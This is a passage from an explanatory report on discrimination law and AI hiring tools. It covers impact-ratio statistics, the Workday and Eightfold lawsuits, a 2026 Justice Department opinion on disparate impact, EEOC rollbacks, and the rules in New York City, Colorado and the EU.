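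Under the guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 30 and 20 percent about one time in ten. An investigator would need about 9,800 applicants in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 50 percent from one of 48 percent. Few employers have that many applicants for one job, but a company that screens applicants for many employers may.

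The impact ratio and a paired-résumé audit also measure different things, because real applicants differ in their qualifications. Suppose 50 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B are qualified. If a tool selects every qualified person from A but rejects one in six qualified people from B, it selects 50 percent of each group. The impact ratio is then 1, even though the tool discriminates against qualified people from B.

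### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. HR Dive (2026) reports his claim that companies using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 positions. Because he sued Workday rather than those companies, the court first had to decide whether a supplier could be liable.

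In July 2024, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected the plaintiff's argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted his argument that it could be an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The amount of automation was important to this conclusion, so a company that supplied only a spreadsheet for sorting applications would probably not be an agent.

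Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let most of the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. Once both sides have gathered evidence, Workday can argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a single case.

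Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." She also ruled that the applicants could use common evidence to show whether the system had a disparate impact, even though some employers rely on its recommendations more than others. Employers' use of human reviewers therefore did not stop the collective action.

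On 6 March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that argument in other cases, so a higher court could still end this part of the lawsuit. Lin dismissed some claims under California law. She also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities.

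The plaintiffs filed a new version of their complaint three weeks later. It alleges that the tools use information often associated with such illnesses, including gaps in employment, medical leave, and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. This information would be a proxy for disability.

In June 2026, Lin allowed the disability claim and the California claims to proceed. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside California. They can use the state's law because they allege that the screening and rejection decisions came from Workday's operations there. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called Workday's objection "odd" because its logic would seem to subject the company to the laws of all 50 states.

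Lin also rejected the argument that Workday could not be liable under California law if the employer was not. In California, an agent can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Lin sided with Workday on two smaller points, dismissing a new claim about Asian American applicants and removing allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

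These rulings determine which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday had not disputed that the new disability allegations were detailed enough; it had argued only that the plaintiffs were not allowed to add them. Akin reported in April 2026 that the two sides were exchanging evidence.

Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because a model can use proxies for a characteristic it never receives. The possibility of proxies does not show that Workday's tools use them. The most useful evidence would be the tools' selection rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

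A disparity in those rates would not settle the age claim either, because federal age discrimination law lets an employer defend a practice by showing that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age. This defense is generally easier to prove than business necessity.

### A different claim against Eightfold

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, are suing under consumer-reporting law, so they do not have to show that any group fared worse than another. They allege that Eightfold AI built reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using unverified information from third parties. According to HR Dive, they say the company then ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold has said it uses information that candidates share or customers provide, and does not scrape social media.

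The main federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain such a report and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The reporting company must investigate disputes and take reasonable steps to make its reports accurate. A central question is whether an AI-generated ranking of applicants counts as such a report.

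If it does, the law would give applicants a remedy for hallucinations that discrimination law does not. A screening tool that invents a gap in someone's career harms that person, but there is no disparate impact if it makes such errors equally often for every group. With a copy of the report, the applicant could have the error corrected. Correcting errors would do little about inherited bias, because an applicant whose report shows the right graduation date has nothing to dispute, even if the model scores people lower for having graduated long ago.

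### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the government's usual approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. It was answering a request from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

The Office argues mainly that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits have a reason to adjust their decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using them would have made it liable. The Office argues that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination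 that it could not lawfully practise itself. It would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

That would make each step of a case harder for applicants. They would have to show that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity. The employer would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and the Office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Screening software is also a selection procedure, though the Office does not list it as an example. Any alternative the applicant proposed would have to be just as effective, taking its cost into account, and the employer would get the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

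Li and colleagues' résumé screeners show how much the last step could matter. The model that explored unfamiliar applicants would have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic people than the one that repeated past success, but the company would have hired slightly fewer of its picks. Under the Office's test, an employer could keep the model that repeated past success because the alternative is less effective.

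The Office has a point about incentives, since an employer can guarantee an impact ratio of 1 by taking the same share of every group, even if this means rejecting some qualified people because of their race. But its interpretation is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office says there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Supreme Court, however, said that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Office also presumes that a high-school graduation requirement is related to the job, but this is one of the two requirements the Court rejected in *Griggs*.

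The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the Office ignores more than 50 years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991. The 1991 act overrode part of a 1989 ruling that had made these cases harder to win, and it put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers. The Office nonetheless describes Congress as having merely "acquiesced" in the Supreme Court's interpretation in *Griggs*.

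### What the opinion changes

The Justice Department told businesses that they could use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII simply because the results differ between groups. *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the department's opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. An employer that relied on the department's assurance could still face a private lawsuit, and *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points out that employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers.

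The opinion also does not affect state law. Fourteen state attorneys general responded to it in September 2026, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes that some states have recently strengthened disparate-impact claims under their own laws.

The Office expressly excluded age discrimination from its opinion because the Constitution restricts distinctions based on age less strictly than those based on race. The opinion therefore does not cover the collective action against Workday, which alleges age discrimination. Audits of language models have found the most consistent bias by age, though those findings are not evidence about Workday's tools.

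According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, lawyers see the opinion as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

### The federal retreat from enforcement

The EEOC supported Mobley against Workday's early attempt to have the case dismissed, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that the agency later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

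On 28 October 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to withdraw its guidance against considering arrest and conviction records in employment decisions (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, and the plan has gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists target dates of November 2026 for the final decision and January 2027 for it to take effect, but such dates often slip. The federal government's personnel office had already removed the guidelines from its own rules in July, according to NT Lakis.

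Without the guidelines, employers would still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, but they would lose an officially approved way to show that a test is valid. Courts might keep using the guidelines' principles because they have relied on them for decades, so employers have good reason to keep checking their impact ratios.

The agency is also cutting back the data that employers have to report or keep. On 8 December 2026, it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). When the agency proposed the change in July, its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, while former Democratic commissioners said the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination (Olson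 and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

The EEOC also plans to drop the requirement that employers keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This less prominent proposal may matter more for hiring software, because calculating an impact ratio requires data on rejected applicants, and the annual reports covered only the people a company employed.

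### New York City, Colorado and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

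The law does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the result might help someone sue under other laws. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The city's rules apply only to tools whose output outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgment. An employer may therefore decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters make the final choice, even though experiments have found that reviewers often follow biased recommendations.

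The required calculation can also miss a problem. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose the scores of two equal-sized groups follow bell curves whose averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other will score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent will select about 6 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second, a ratio of about two-thirds.

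Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place.

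In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that would have required employers using high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The state postponed the law until the end of June 2026, then replaced it before that date with one that takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It puts most duties on the developer, who must examine the training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign trained people to that oversight and tell candidates that the system is in use. The act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the United States, by contrast, the EEOC is proposing to require fewer records of such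 data.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers recruitment.
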